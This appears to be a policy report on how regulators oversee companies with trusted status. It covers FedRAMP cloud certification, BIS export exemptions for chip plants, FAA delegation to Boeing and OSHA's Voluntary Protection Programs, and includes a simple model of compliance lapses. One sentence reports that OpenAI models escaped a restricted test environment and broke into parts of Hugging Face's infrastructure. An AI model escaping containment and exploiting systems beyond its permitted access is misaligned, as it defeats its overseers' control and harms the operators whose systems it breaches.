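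The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attached stricter guidelines to its AI diffusion framework in January 2025. The *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* would have required an operator to account for its chips at each facility, including any it had lost, damaged, moved or resold, because an operator could otherwise explain a smuggled chip as a broken one. The operator would also have had to tell BIS whenever it failed to meet a requirement, and keep its records for five years. A company that reported its own failures would have risked losing its status, so the reporting duty needed some other check.

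As part of that check, BIS would have required an assessor that had already completed a certification at FedRAMP's highest level to attest to the data centre's security each year. This would have given officials an outside opinion, though the operator would presumably have paid for it. No operator seems to have gone through any part of this process. The guidelines were still in the printed regulations in August 2026, more than a year after Commerce told its officials not to enforce the framework.

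### FedRAMP's contact tests

In 2025, FedRAMP tried to contact cloud providers about an emergency directive from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets security requirements for civilian federal agencies. Many messages never got through because the providers had neglected their inboxes and ticketing systems. FedRAMP then required every certified service to keep a working security inbox and began testing the inboxes each quarter.

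FedRAMP ran the first test on 9 March 2026. According to its *Testing Readiness* (2026), 80 percent of 635 cloud services responded, and 93 percent of those met the deadline. About a quarter of all services therefore missed the deadline or did not answer, even though FedRAMP had announced three weeks before the test that it would take place between 2 and 13 March. Services that handle the most sensitive data had the highest response rate, at 88 percent, compared with 77 percent for the large group at the middle level.

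FedRAMP also used the test to ask about a separate rule, which requires providers to publish guidance on configuring their services securely. Of those that replied, 91 percent said they already complied, or about 73 percent of all the services once those that never replied are counted. FedRAMP did not say that it had checked the answers.

By the third test, in July, the grace period for the inbox rule had expired, and a provider that failed could lose its certificate. FedRAMP's *Emergency Test* (2026) gave providers a week to fill in an online form, and FedRAMP did not accept replies by email. Each provider had to enter an email address, its FedRAMP number and a unique code, and to confirm that it knew of other deadlines and would adopt new rules on software flaws.

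FedRAMP (2026) reported that 652 services, or 99 percent, responded this time and ten did not. The ten included products from large contractors, such as Accenture Federal Services and CGI Federal, and from small firms. FedRAMP named them publicly and gave them two weeks to submit a corrective action plan or lose their certificates.

The penalty probably explains much of the improvement, but the two tests differed in other ways. Providers had four more months to repair their inboxes, and some had already been through two tests. In July, FedRAMP also sent four follow-up emails to providers that had not replied, writing to sales contacts as well as security contacts. It looked through its files for other addresses and asked agencies that used the services for help. The 99 percent includes an unstated number of providers that answered late, which FedRAMP reported to agencies but did not name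 publicly. A real emergency directive might not leave a week for reminders, so the share that answered the first email would be a better measure of readiness. FedRAMP has said it plans to publish response times.

The test measures whether a message from FedRAMP reaches someone who can complete a form. A provider could pass while storing federal data unencrypted or ignoring a flaw that hackers were already using. FedRAMP tells providers to forward emergency messages to a senior security official, but a completed form does not show that they did, or that the official could have acted on a real warning. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a company that does not notice five emails and a request to its customers for help may well be neglecting the service too.

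Because the test is narrow, it costs little, covers every service, and has a result that no assessor can soften to please a client. FedRAMP could make the test harder without losing these advantages, for instance by asking each provider to state within a day whether it runs a particular version of some software. To answer, a provider would need an accurate inventory of its systems, which it would also need in a real emergency.

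### From monthly scans to continuous reporting

Most certified cloud services have scanned for security flaws once a month, using software that compares their systems against lists of known vulnerabilities. In June 2026, FedRAMP (2026) called this insufficient. A flaw disclosed the day after a monthly scan can go undetected for weeks, and agencies can't tell from a long list of results which flaws an attacker could actually use.

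On 10 June CISA issued a directive telling agencies to decide which flaws to fix first based on whether attackers can reach the flaw from outside, whether anyone is already exploiting it, whether an attack can be automated, and how much damage an attack would do. FedRAMP was already preparing similar rules for cloud providers. It had intended to make them mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after the directive, it brought the start forward to 7 December 2026 and the end of the grace period to 7 March 2027.

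Under the new rules, a provider looks for flaws continuously and evaluates whether an attacker could probably reach each one over the internet and exploit it. It must assume that an attack can be automated, which makes the flaw more urgent, unless it has evidence otherwise. It must meet CISA's deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, unless it has a valid technical reason not to. For other flaws, it may reduce the danger first, for example by taking the affected server off the internet, and repair the software later.

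Some companies have told FedRAMP that they lack the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. Waterman, FedRAMP's director, replied that such companies should not be allowed to sell to federal agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). He spoke after OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and exploited unknown flaws to break into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Defenders need to act faster against attackers like these, though a scan for known flaws would not have found the ones the models used.

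The provider still decides whether a flaw is reachable and whether a technical reason for delay is valid, and it has a commercial interest in both decisions. Faster reporting makes the information officials receive more current but no more independent. Coalfire, which sells FedRAMP assessments, reports that critics fear providers will race to meet the reporting requirements without improving security much. Officials could guard against this by choosing a few flaws that a provider had rated as unreachable and trying to reach them from outside.

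FedRAMP planned to use its next inbox test, which it announced on 10 November, to learn how far providers had got with the new rules. Its list of public notices contained no result by early December. Providers that miss the December date can keep their certificates until March under a corrective action plan, but FedRAMP will notify every agency that they are doing so.

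## Why compliance declines after certification

Officials who monitor certified companies find only some lapses. A simple model shows how many companies will be out of compliance as a result after a scheme has run for some years.

Suppose that certified companies lapse at a rate *a* per year, and that officials find and correct existing lapses at a rate *b* per year. If *x* is the share of companies out of compliance, new lapses add *a*(1 − *x*) to it each year and corrections take away *bx*. The share stops changing when these two amounts are equal, which happens at

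*x* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

For example, suppose that 5 percent of compliant companies lapse each year, so *a* is 0.05. Officials review each company every three years on average, and a review catches 60 percent of lapses, so *b* is 0.6 divided by 3, or 0.2. In the long run, 0.05 / 0.25, or 20 percent, of certified companies are out of compliance. The 5 percent is invented, but the table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

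| Scenario | *a* | *b* | Long-run share out of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every three years, 60 percent of lapses caught | 0.05 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Twice as many reviews | 0.05 | 0.4 | 11% |
| Half as many reviews | 0.05 | 0.1 | 33% |
| Same reviews, 90 percent of lapses caught | 0.05 | 0.3 | 14% |
| Same reviews, half as many lapses | 0.025 | 0.2 | 11% |

Halving the lapse rate does as much good as doubling the review rate, because only the ratio of the two matters. Officials who cannot afford more inspectors could therefore get the same result from heavier penalties or clearer rules, if these halve the lapse rate.

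If every company complies on the day a scheme opens, about 4 percent will be out of compliance after one year, 11 percent after three and 18 percent after ten. Without reviews, about 40 percent would be out of compliance after ten years. Because lapses build up over time, an evaluation in the first year or two will make the scheme look better than it turns out to be. Reviewers will also report fewer lapses than exist. If 20 percent of companies are out of compliance and reviewers catch 60 percent of lapses, they will find problems at only 12 percent of the companies they visit.

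### What breaks the model

The formula assumes that reviews come at random times. If officials review every company exactly every three years, the average share falls to about 15 percent, because no company ever waits longer than that. But a company that knows the date can correct lapses just before the review, which may cancel the gain.

A more important assumption is that a lapse missed at one review has the same 60 percent chance of being found at the next. Suppose instead that reviewers always notice the three-fifths of lapses their checklist covers and never notice the rest. Companies then acquire lapses that are never corrected at a rate of 2 percent a year. After ten years 18 percent of companies have one, and after twenty years 33 percent do. More reviews of the same kind would not find these lapses, so officials would have to ask different questions.

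The model also treats finding a lapse and correcting it as one event. If officials let a company keep its status for years after they find a problem, *b* is low no matter how good the reviewers are.

In practice neither rate stays constant. A change of owner may make a company more likely to lapse, and a budget cut may reduce reviews of every company at once. The two rates can also affect each other. A company that dismisses its compliance staff is more likely to lapse, and its reports to the government will probably get worse too. Frequent reviews may also deter lapses, in which case the formula understates their value.

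Finally, the model counts companies and not harm. A late form and a database of unencrypted federal records each count as one lapse.

### The engineers missing from Microsoft's plan

For nearly a decade Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain US government computer systems, until reporters exposed the practice in July 2025. The Defense Department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft worked around this by having "digital escorts", US personnel with security clearances, supervise the foreign engineers and carry out the work as the engineers directed.

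Many escorts were former military personnel hired for their clearances, and they often knew far less about the software than the engineers did. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, told ProPublica that if someone ran a script called "fix_servers.sh" that did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who said he had helped develop the arrangement, replied that audit logs and other safeguards could alert Microsoft or the government to a problem. However, someone with the right skills has to read those logs.

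Microsoft sent the Defense Department's IT agency a 125-page security plan in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft explained in a few paragraphs that employees who had not passed a background screening could get access only with a screened escort. According to ProPublica, which obtained a copy, Microsoft did not mention that these employees included foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. The agency accepted the plan.

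Microsoft maintains that it disclosed the escort arrangement and that the government approved it. It did disclose the escorts, and the government did approve them, but officials could not have learned from the plan whom the escorts were accompanying. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Defense Department, called it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor" and said the company should admit it was wrong.

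The annual assessments did not bring the practice to officials' attention either. Kratos, Microsoft's assessor, told ProPublica that it determines whether a company has documented its security controls accurately, but did not say whether Microsoft had. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, though not directly to federal officials. An assessor who compared Microsoft's plan with its practice would have found that escorts accompanied unscreened staff, as the plan said, so the same review can miss this kind of lapse every year.

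Microsoft's behaviour may not have changed after certification. The company said that its security documents had contained similar wording for years, so the gap may have existed when the government first approved some of the services. The same arrangement covered GCC High, the Office 365 version that FedRAMP approved despite its reviewers' doubts. The Justice Department allowed only US citizens to help maintain its systems unless it granted a waiver. Microsoft acknowledged to ProPublica that it had not mentioned foreign engineers in the written plan it gave the department, but said it had told officials about them before 2020. If so, either the officials who knew did not object, or the knowledge was lost when staff moved on, because later reviewers could not check a spoken disclosure.

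After the reports, Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on government systems. According to ProPublica, the Defense Department sent the company a letter describing a "breach of trust" and opened an investigation into whether any of the engineers had compromised national security. Security experts had described an opportunity for spying and sabotage, not evidence that anyone had used it.

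The department also rewrote its rules. ProPublica reported that only people from "non-adversarial countries" may now work on its cloud systems, and that the escorts must be technically qualified. The rules and the practice now match because Microsoft had to stop using its engineers in China and the department accepted in writing that foreigners could do some of the work under escort. Officials would probably have found the problem years earlier if they had asked a precise question, for instance by requiring each provider to list every country from which someone could direct work on a government system.

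### FedRAMP's smaller staff and faster approvals

Oversight can weaken even when a certified company does nothing different. In January 2025 FedRAMP's annual budget of $22 million fell by half, and its allocation for the following fiscal year was $10 million. Its headcount fell from 80 to 28 by September 2025, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025). In July it had been 20, before the programme hired some new contractors and staff, according to Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025). FedRAMP wanted to grow back to 43 but still had only about two dozen employees in March 2026.

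Approvals almost tripled over the same period, from 49 in fiscal year 2024 (MeriTalk, 2025) to 144 in fiscal year 2025 (FedRAMP, 2025). Of the 144, 131 came through the traditional route and 13 through the new 20x route.

FedRAMP managed this by moving nearly all its staff to one task. When the fiscal year began in October 2024, almost 90 cloud services were waiting for approval, and final decisions were taking more than a year and sometimes close to two. By December the programme had set most other work aside to clear this backlog. Its board also allowed a lighter final review, in which FedRAMP staff would check that agencies had the information they needed to judge the risk, instead of trying to eliminate all risk themselves. The final review then took less than 30 days.

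People who had worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp for industry. GSA, which houses FedRAMP, replied that the programme now "operates with strengthened oversight and accountability mechanisms". FedRAMP defends itself by saying that the old system was in crisis. It had approved only just over 350 services in 13 years, and a few overworked agency security teams held up improvements to services that the government already used. According to FedRAMP, the old requirements also pushed companies to build separate government versions of their products that were worse than the commercial ones.

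This defence has some merit. A slow review does not protect anyone if agencies use the product while they wait, as they did with GCC High. The rise in approvals also doesn't prove that standards fell, because many of the packages in the backlog had already been through an assessor and a sponsoring agency. Re-testing samples of the services approved in 2025 and in earlier years would better show whether standards fell, but FedRAMP does not appear to have done so.

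The stronger criticism is about oversight after approval, because every new certificate adds a service that somebody has to monitor. FedRAMP had more than four approved services per staff member before the cuts, and roughly 28 by mid-2026. This increase overstates the loss of oversight, because agencies and private assessors have always done most of the monitoring, and FedRAMP's quarterly inbox tests reach every provider with little labour. But FedRAMP staff are the people who can notice when an assessor has been too lenient, as they did with Kratos.

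Waterman, FedRAMP's director, said the staff shortage from the cuts "will affect our ability to deliver, full stop". The programme called hiring and keeping qualified people its biggest risk, and it had counted on new staff to take over some of the monitoring from agencies. In January 2026 Waterman announced a "FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service" that would recruit security engineers, though MeriTalk (2026) reported that he offered few details. By November FedRAMP was aiming to certify thousands of services, according to Will. Unless automated checks replace a great deal of human work, each official will have many more services to oversee.

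### Boeing's delegation

The FAA has relied on aircraft makers for much longer than FedRAMP has existed. Boeing received its present form of delegation in 2009. The delegation covers airworthiness certificates and work on new designs, production, and major repairs and alterations. The Boeing employees who do this work are called unit members.

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to a false sensor reading by repeatedly pushing each aircraft's nose down. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about this software. The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed believed the software activated only in a rare high-speed manoeuvre. Boeing had extended it to low speeds, and the technical pilots did not correct the group's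 mistake. A jury later acquitted one of the technical pilots of fraud.

Delegation alone does not explain this failure, because the FAA had kept the decision about training for itself. Its officials relied on an out-of-date description that only the company could correct. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes also criticised the delegation, concluding in 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had in several instances failed to pass on important safety information.

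Congress responded with a law that, among other things, ordered an outside review of companies with this kind of authority. An expert panel began the review in March 2023 and reported in February 2024. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, used seven surveys, conducted over 250 interviews and met employees at six sites. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

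The panel found that Boeing's written safety procedures matched the FAA's framework and the international one, so an inspector who read only the manuals would have passed the company on this point. But in practice the procedures were complex and kept changing, and employees were confused about their part in them. Senior managers and other staff also had different views of the company's safety culture.

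The panel also looked at whether unit members could safely report problems. Boeing had reorganised the unit's management, which reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide who is temporarily laid off, and the panel thought this affected how well unit members did their job. In the model, fear of retaliation lowers *b*, because the people best placed to notice a lapse have a reason to keep quiet. The panel did not estimate how often anyone had given in to such pressure, and Congress had not asked it to investigate particular accidents. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

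#### Taking powers back and returning them

When the FAA took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and later the 787, it left Boeing's other powers in place. This let the agency correct one weakness without finding staff for all the work Boeing did on its behalf, though its inspectors had to do the final check on these aircraft for years.

The FAA returned Boeing's power to issue certificates in stages, starting with a trial in which the two issued them in alternate weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, study quality trends, and observe whether employees could report safety problems without fear of retribution.

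The comparable findings from the trial are some of the best evidence that delegation can work, since two sets of people checked the same kinds of aircraft from the same production lines. However, the FAA announced the result without giving the number of findings, so outsiders can't tell how large a difference the trial could have detected. The trial also tested only the last stage of production. The dangerous software on the 737 MAX was part of the approved design, so an inspector checking that a finished aircraft matched that design would have passed it. The trial therefore supports letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, but it provides little evidence about Boeing's work on new designs.

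Delegation also weakens oversight less if officials spend the time it saves supervising the company. If the FAA later reassigns the inspectors freed by delegation, or cuts their posts, the arrangement will be riskier even though Boeing's powers have not changed.

### Workplaces exempt from planned inspections

Since 1982 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) for workplaces with exemplary safety systems. A team visits each site before OSHA admits it. The site then submits a yearly self-evaluation, and OSHA returns every one to five years, depending on the type of membership and how long the site has held it. Members are exempt from planned inspections, but OSHA still inspects after deaths, serious injuries and complaints. This was meant to let inspectors spend less time on good employers and more on bad ones.

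OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. *OSHA Voluntary Workplace Safety Program Needs Oversight, Says Study* (Insurance Journal, 2009) summarises the GAO review that followed. At 12 percent of sites, injury or illness rates were above the industry average, although OSHA's goal was for sites to be 50 percent below it. One site's rate was four times the average. Workers died at 30 sites between January 2003 and August 2008, and one site stayed in the programme after three deaths in five years. OSHA's programme files on the 30 sites contained no record of how its regional staff had responded.

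OSHA acknowledged the problem in August 2009, when its acting head gave regional offices 30 days and headquarters 45 days to carry out a list of improvements (Barab, 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*).

Four years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) still found serious weaknesses, judging that 236 of 1,834 sites, or 13 percent, did not fully protect their workers. At 157 of these, injury or illness rates were above the industry average for at least two years. OSHA had cited the other 79 for serious, wilful or repeated violations after inspections prompted by a death, a catastrophic injury, a complaint or a referral.

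The 13 percent is not an estimate of the *x* in the model, because some of the 236 may have had good safety systems and bad luck, while other sites may have had dangerous lapses that had not yet hurt anyone. But the share of sites with high injury rates was similar in the two audits, at 12 percent in GAO's and 9 percent in the later one, which used a somewhat different measure. That is roughly what one would expect if lapses and corrections had reached a balance that the 2009 reforms shifted only a little.

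#### Finding problems and leaving them alone

OSHA knew about most of these 236 sites, and its rules allowed many of them to stay. It acted on injury rates only after a site's average over three years, or up to four years for small sites, was too high. The site then had two more years to lower its rate before it had to leave. A site could therefore spend six years above the industry average while exempt from planned inspections.

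If every failing site took the full six years to leave or recover, *b* would be one-sixth, or about 0.17, even if OSHA noticed each failure. With 5 percent of sites lapsing each year, 23 percent would be failing at any time. The actual share would be lower, because six years is the maximum and some sites improve sooner.

OSHA had also relaxed the test itself. Since 2003 it had compared a site's three-year injury rate with the highest of the three most recent industry averages, so a site failed only if it did worse than its industry's worst year of the three. OSHA had a sensible reason, because industry averages vary from year to year, but it acknowledged that the change might give injury rates somewhat less weight. The inspector general accepted the reason for using three years of data but found no justification for waiting so long to act.

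OSHA did not always follow even these lenient rules. Of 108 sites with high rates for three years, it put 75 on improvement plans, and five withdrew. For the remaining 28, OSHA either had no record of any action or admitted that it had not required a plan. Headquarters and the regional offices had different data for 22 of these 28 sites and had not settled which was right.

OSHA often responded mildly to serious violations. Staff visited only about a third of the 79 sites that inspectors had cited, and 55 of the 79 kept their status unchanged. In May 2013 OSHA tightened the rule for the worst cases, and a site's status now becomes inactive within ten days if a death or catastrophe there leads to an inspection.

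Reviews also fell behind schedule. According to OSHA's national data, 200 sites, or 11 percent, were overdue for a visit. After OSHA supplied corrections, the auditors still counted 127 that were at least six months late. OSHA kept its records in 11 databases that gave different counts of the programme's sites. For half of fiscal year 2013, budget cuts limited staff to local travel, and OSHA postponed some visits.

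OSHA agreed to the auditors' recommendations but rejected their harshest conclusion. It said the injury rate was only one of many factors in judging a site, and a site with an above-average rate was not necessarily failing its workers. It thought the vast majority of sites had exemplary systems. The audit doesn't contradict this, since 87 percent of sites showed neither of the auditors' warning signs.

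#### Whether the exemption makes workers safer

OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs* reports that 1,006 sites outside construction had injury and illness rates 53 percent below their industries' averages in 2024. Nearly half recorded no injuries or illnesses. These large differences suggest that OSHA has been right to regard most of these sites as safer than average.

Low injury rates at sites in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs are not evidence that membership makes a site safer. OSHA admits only sites with low rates, and those whose rates rise too far eventually leave, so the average will look good even if membership has no effect. The sites also report the numbers themselves. OSHA says it checks them, but in 2013 auditors compared 63 on-site evaluations with the data behind employers' yearly reports and found that in 38 cases the rates differed by more than half. A better study would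 track sites before and after they joined and compare them with similar sites that never did. GAO recommended in 2004 that OSHA evaluate the programme's effect. OSHA hired a consulting firm, but the study was flawed, and by 2009 the agency had not replaced it.

In its *Statement for the Record* (2025) to Congress, the United Steelworkers union described mixed experiences at VPP sites where it represents workers. Some local branches said the programme had made employers take safety more seriously. At another site, a union representative pointed out that the instructions for shutting off machines before maintenance left out how much energy the machines used. The manager answered that the company did not need to change anything because it had VPP status. Another employer went from VPP to OSHA's list of severe violators. The union concluded that no employer is permanently a good one, because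 owners and workplace culture change.

The union wants OSHA to end the exemption, and argues that ordinary planned inspections might have prevented two deaths at VPP sites, those of an apprentice electrician and a worker caught in a flash fire. But the same statement includes an estimate that OSHA would need 185 years to inspect every American workplace once. OSHA concentrates its planned inspections on dangerous industries, so a chemical plant would not wait that long, but many ordinary workplaces might never be inspected. A VPP site visited on schedule, every three to five years, may be watched more closely than a similar site outside the programme, so the exemption does most harm when those visits are late.

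OSHA has acknowledged that VPP stretches its resources and makes it harder to ensure the quality of applicants, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA seeks comment on ways to modernize and improve VPP*. VPP has shrunk from a peak of 2,436 sites in 2010 to 1,883 in 2024, which should make site visits easier to keep up, but OSHA's staff is shrinking too. A Department of Labor budget request for fiscal year 2027 would give the agency 1,550 full-time positions, down from 1,797 two years earlier, while reserving at least $3.5 million for VPP.

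## Withdrawing trusted status

OSHA's rules can give a workplace with a high injury rate six years before it has to leave the Voluntary Protection Programs. Officials in the two main schemes can act much faster. The committee that runs the validated end-user (VEU) programme can remove a chip plant without alleging any wrongdoing, and FedRAMP can revoke a cloud service's certificate within a month of an unanswered email. In practice, how far officials go depends largely on who else the withdrawal would hurt.

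### Who can revoke, and how

The VEU committee needs only a majority vote to remove a plant, or to remove individual items from the plant's list without changing the rest of its status. A department that loses the vote can appeal to a higher interagency committee, but BIS's published procedures include no appeal for the company and list no grounds for removal.

BIS doesn't have to warn the company either, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it amend the list without first proposing the change, inviting comments or delaying the effective date. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, whose plant in Nanjing held a similar exemption, had warned in its annual report that the US government could revoke the exemption at any time, according to heise online's *Fab in China*.

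FedRAMP alone decides whether to revoke a provider's certificate, but it does so when the provider fails duties set out in published rules. It has also tended to offer a corrective action plan before revoking.

| | VEU programme | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An interagency committee, by majority | FedRAMP |
| Grounds | None listed in the committee's procedures | Failure to meet continuing duties |
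| Notice | None required; 120 days in 2025 | About two weeks after the July 2026 inbox test; months for new rules |
| Company's recourse | None in the committee's procedures | A corrective action plan |
| Steps short of removal | Suspension, or removal of single items | Warnings to agencies, or a public "in remediation" mark |

The proposed exemption for cloud providers that catch abuse would have been the easiest status to withdraw. A provider that lost it would only have had to start checking its customers' identities like other providers, and those customers could have kept using the service, so officials would have had little reason to hesitate.

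### Three chip plants lose their status

BIS published the rule removing the Samsung, SK hynix and former Intel plants on 2 September 2025, and it took effect on 31 December. In the rule, BIS stated only that the committee had decided to remove them, without alleging a violation or giving a reason.

BIS gave its reason in a press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). It called the arrangement a "Biden-era loophole" that let a few foreign companies equip Chinese plants without licences, a privilege that no American-owned plant had. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, said the administration wanted to close loopholes that put American companies at a disadvantage.

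BIS called the VEU program a "loophole", although officials had granted the status deliberately. When BIS imposed sweeping licence requirements on chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022, it gave Samsung and SK hynix a waiver, which it replaced a year later with broader VEU entries. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is 'Loophole,' Plans to Delist Samsung, SK Hynix*, the agency said when it made the change that it had coordinated with Seoul to keep chip supplies steady. Officials later ended the plants' privileges in the name of fair competition, and neither explanation concerned how the plants had behaved.

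The committee can use classified information, so it may have had worries that it did not publish. But BIS would hardly have announced, in the same press release, that it intended to license the plants to keep operating if it had caught them diverting equipment. BIS could also have addressed the fairness concern by offering American-owned plants the same status. Instead, it chose to tighten the rules for everyone, and it said it did not intend to license equipment that would expand capacity or upgrade technology at plants in China.

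The law required no delay, so the 120 days were a concession that gave the companies time to apply for licences before the old permission ran out. BIS estimated that the 1,000 extra applications a year would take 495 hours, or about half an hour each. That estimate covers submitting the form but not the time officials in several departments spend reviewing each application, which the VEU programme was supposed to save.

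The September rule did not cover TSMC's Nanjing plant, but TSMC announced separately that the plant would lose its status on the same date, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* explains. Investors reacted mildly, since the plant had brought in only about 2.4 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2024. The Korean companies had more to lose. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix has large plants in Wuxi and Dalian. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments*, these sites together make a substantial share of the world's memory chips. Memory prices were already rising because of demand from AI data centres.

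### From open-ended status to annual licences

At the end of December 2025, the US government approved licences for Samsung and SK hynix covering 2026. From 2027 they would have to reapply every year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025). TSMC also received an annual licence for its Nanjing plant. *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China* (Jin and Lee, 2025) quotes the company as saying that its suppliers would not need their own licences.

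This looks less like a return to case-by-case approval than the September rule suggested. If a single licence covers a plant's suppliers for a year, most of the 1,000 applications may never have been filed. The annual licence resembles validated status, except that it expires after a year, whereas VEU status had no renewal date, and it limits how much equipment suppliers may ship.

The first renewal was difficult. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two separate negotiations over the Dalian plant, one for a 2027 licence for equipment to keep the plant running and another for equipment to fill empty factory space, which would expand production. *반도체 장비 반입 진통에 美통제법까지…삼성·SK '中리스크' 겹겹* (2026), from the South Korean business newspaper Edaily, reported on 1 December that Samsung and SK hynix were still negotiating annual permission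 for their Chinese plants, a month before the 2026 licences ran out.

The expansion request had become tied to an investment in the United States. Solidigm, SK hynix's American subsidiary, planned to spend about $45 billion on two memory-chip plants in New York, and argued that more production in Dalian would help pay for them. Its executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times between late August and early November. One person told Reuters that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler appeared eager to work something out at the first of these meetings. But in late October, Kessler still said the United States did not want more American equipment going to China to expand or upgrade plants. Leland Miller, who sits on a congressional commission on US-China relations, said nothing would happen "without a green light from the White House".

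Annual renewal gives officials leverage to enforce security conditions or to bargain over something else. Up to early November, Commerce had neither traded the expansion for the New York plants nor formally refused the licence. The companies must plan around a permission that lasts a year. In August, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that both were raising spending on equipment for their Chinese flash-memory plants through 2027, even as their access to Western tools became less predictable. Some of that may be ordinary modernisation, but a company that fears losing its next licence also has a reason to buy early.

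### Less trust without removal

Officials can also reduce what a status allows. In December 2009 BIS suspended the validated status of Aviza Technology China, one of the companies whose approval the Wisconsin Project had opposed. BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User* (2009) did this by amending the public list, the same procedure BIS uses for removal.

A rule of November 2026 went further by reducing the authority of a whole group of trusted companies at once. BIS presumes that a logic chip made with an advanced process is an AI chip that needs a licence. Until November, a chip factory or one of 24 approved packaging firms could overcome the presumption by checking the chip. An approved packager could confirm, for instance, that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Smaller chip designers without approved status of their own relied on these checks, according to 이 (2026) in the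 South Korean newspaper Electronic Times (*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*).

The packaging firms stayed on the approved list, but their checks no longer count for designers based in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or owned by companies there. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS worried that Chinese companies were setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering chips just under the transistor limit. A packager could count the transistors correctly and still clear a chip for a front company, so better packagers would not have solved the problem.

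Morrison Foerster notes that BIS filed the rule on 16 November and put it into effect on 19 November. Companies that kept their validated status therefore had three days to prepare, while the three plants that lost theirs outright had 120. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) summarises press reports that Samsung and TSMC told Chinese customers they would halt some shipments until they had US licences. Nobody has confirmed how many chips this affected. One industry source expected the government to license ordinary smartphone chips, but thought the delay could still disrupt production considerably.

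### How FedRAMP removes a cloud service

The ten services that ignored FedRAMP's inbox test in July 2026 had until 4 August to send a corrective action plan. FedRAMP said it would revoke the certificates of those that missed the deadline on 5 August. In the plan, the provider had to promise a working inbox by 31 August. Providers that had answered the test late also had to send a plan by 4 August, but FedRAMP would keep their names private if they did.

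Five days before naming the ten, FedRAMP changed its public Marketplace to show agencies this kind of trouble. According to FedRAMP's changelog, a listing can now read "FedRAMP Certified (In Remediation)", and each product's page shows its certification history and any corrective action plan. An agency choosing a product can avoid one in remediation, while existing customers can keep using it. The provider loses new business first, which gives it a reason to fix the fault before a revocation harms anyone else.

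It is unclear what happened to the ten. Neither FedRAMP's public notices, which run to 16 November, nor the changelog mentions the outcome. All ten may have sent plans, or FedRAMP may have revoked some certificates without announcing it. An agency can look up one product's history, but providers would have a better idea of whether FedRAMP carries out its threats if it published a short notice listing the results.

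Some of the ten were harder to remove than others. Removing one, a small firm's awards software, would have caused a minor problem at most. Another was Accenture Federal Services' cloud version of an enterprise resource planning system, which organisations use to run their accounts and purchasing. If FedRAMP revoked that certificate over an unread inbox, an agency using the system would have to accept an uncertified product or move its accounts.

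FedRAMP says it will revoke the certificates of all services that do not follow its new rules on software flaws once the grace period ends on 7 March 2027. It can probably do so if only a handful miss the date, but if a hundred do, including products that whole departments use, it will come under pressure to extend the deadline again.

FedRAMP has proposed the same sequence for reporting security incidents. It would periodically review whether providers know and follow the reporting procedures. A provider that didn't would have to file a corrective action plan and would have three months to comply before it risked revocation, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures*. These reviews would catch a company that reports no incidents because it doesn't know it has to. FedRAMP currently has no duty to look for such companies.

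#### Retiring the older certificates

FedRAMP is also withdrawing a whole class of certificates without finding fault with any provider. Most certified services used the traditional route, Rev5, which the 20x route will replace. FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 certifications after 11 June 2027, and existing ones will stay active until at least 31 December 2028. Existing providers must adopt the new consolidated rules by 1 January 2027, according to MeriTalk, and FedRAMP intends to keep those rules stable until the end of 2028.

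Providers therefore have more than two years to qualify under the new route, and agencies have the same time to find out which of their products will not qualify. But the words "at least" leave room for an extension, and a provider that expects one has less reason to start. FedRAMP already relaxed another limit in June 2026, when it dropped the 12-month term on certificates for participants in the 20x pilot and asked them to show progress at quarterly meetings instead.

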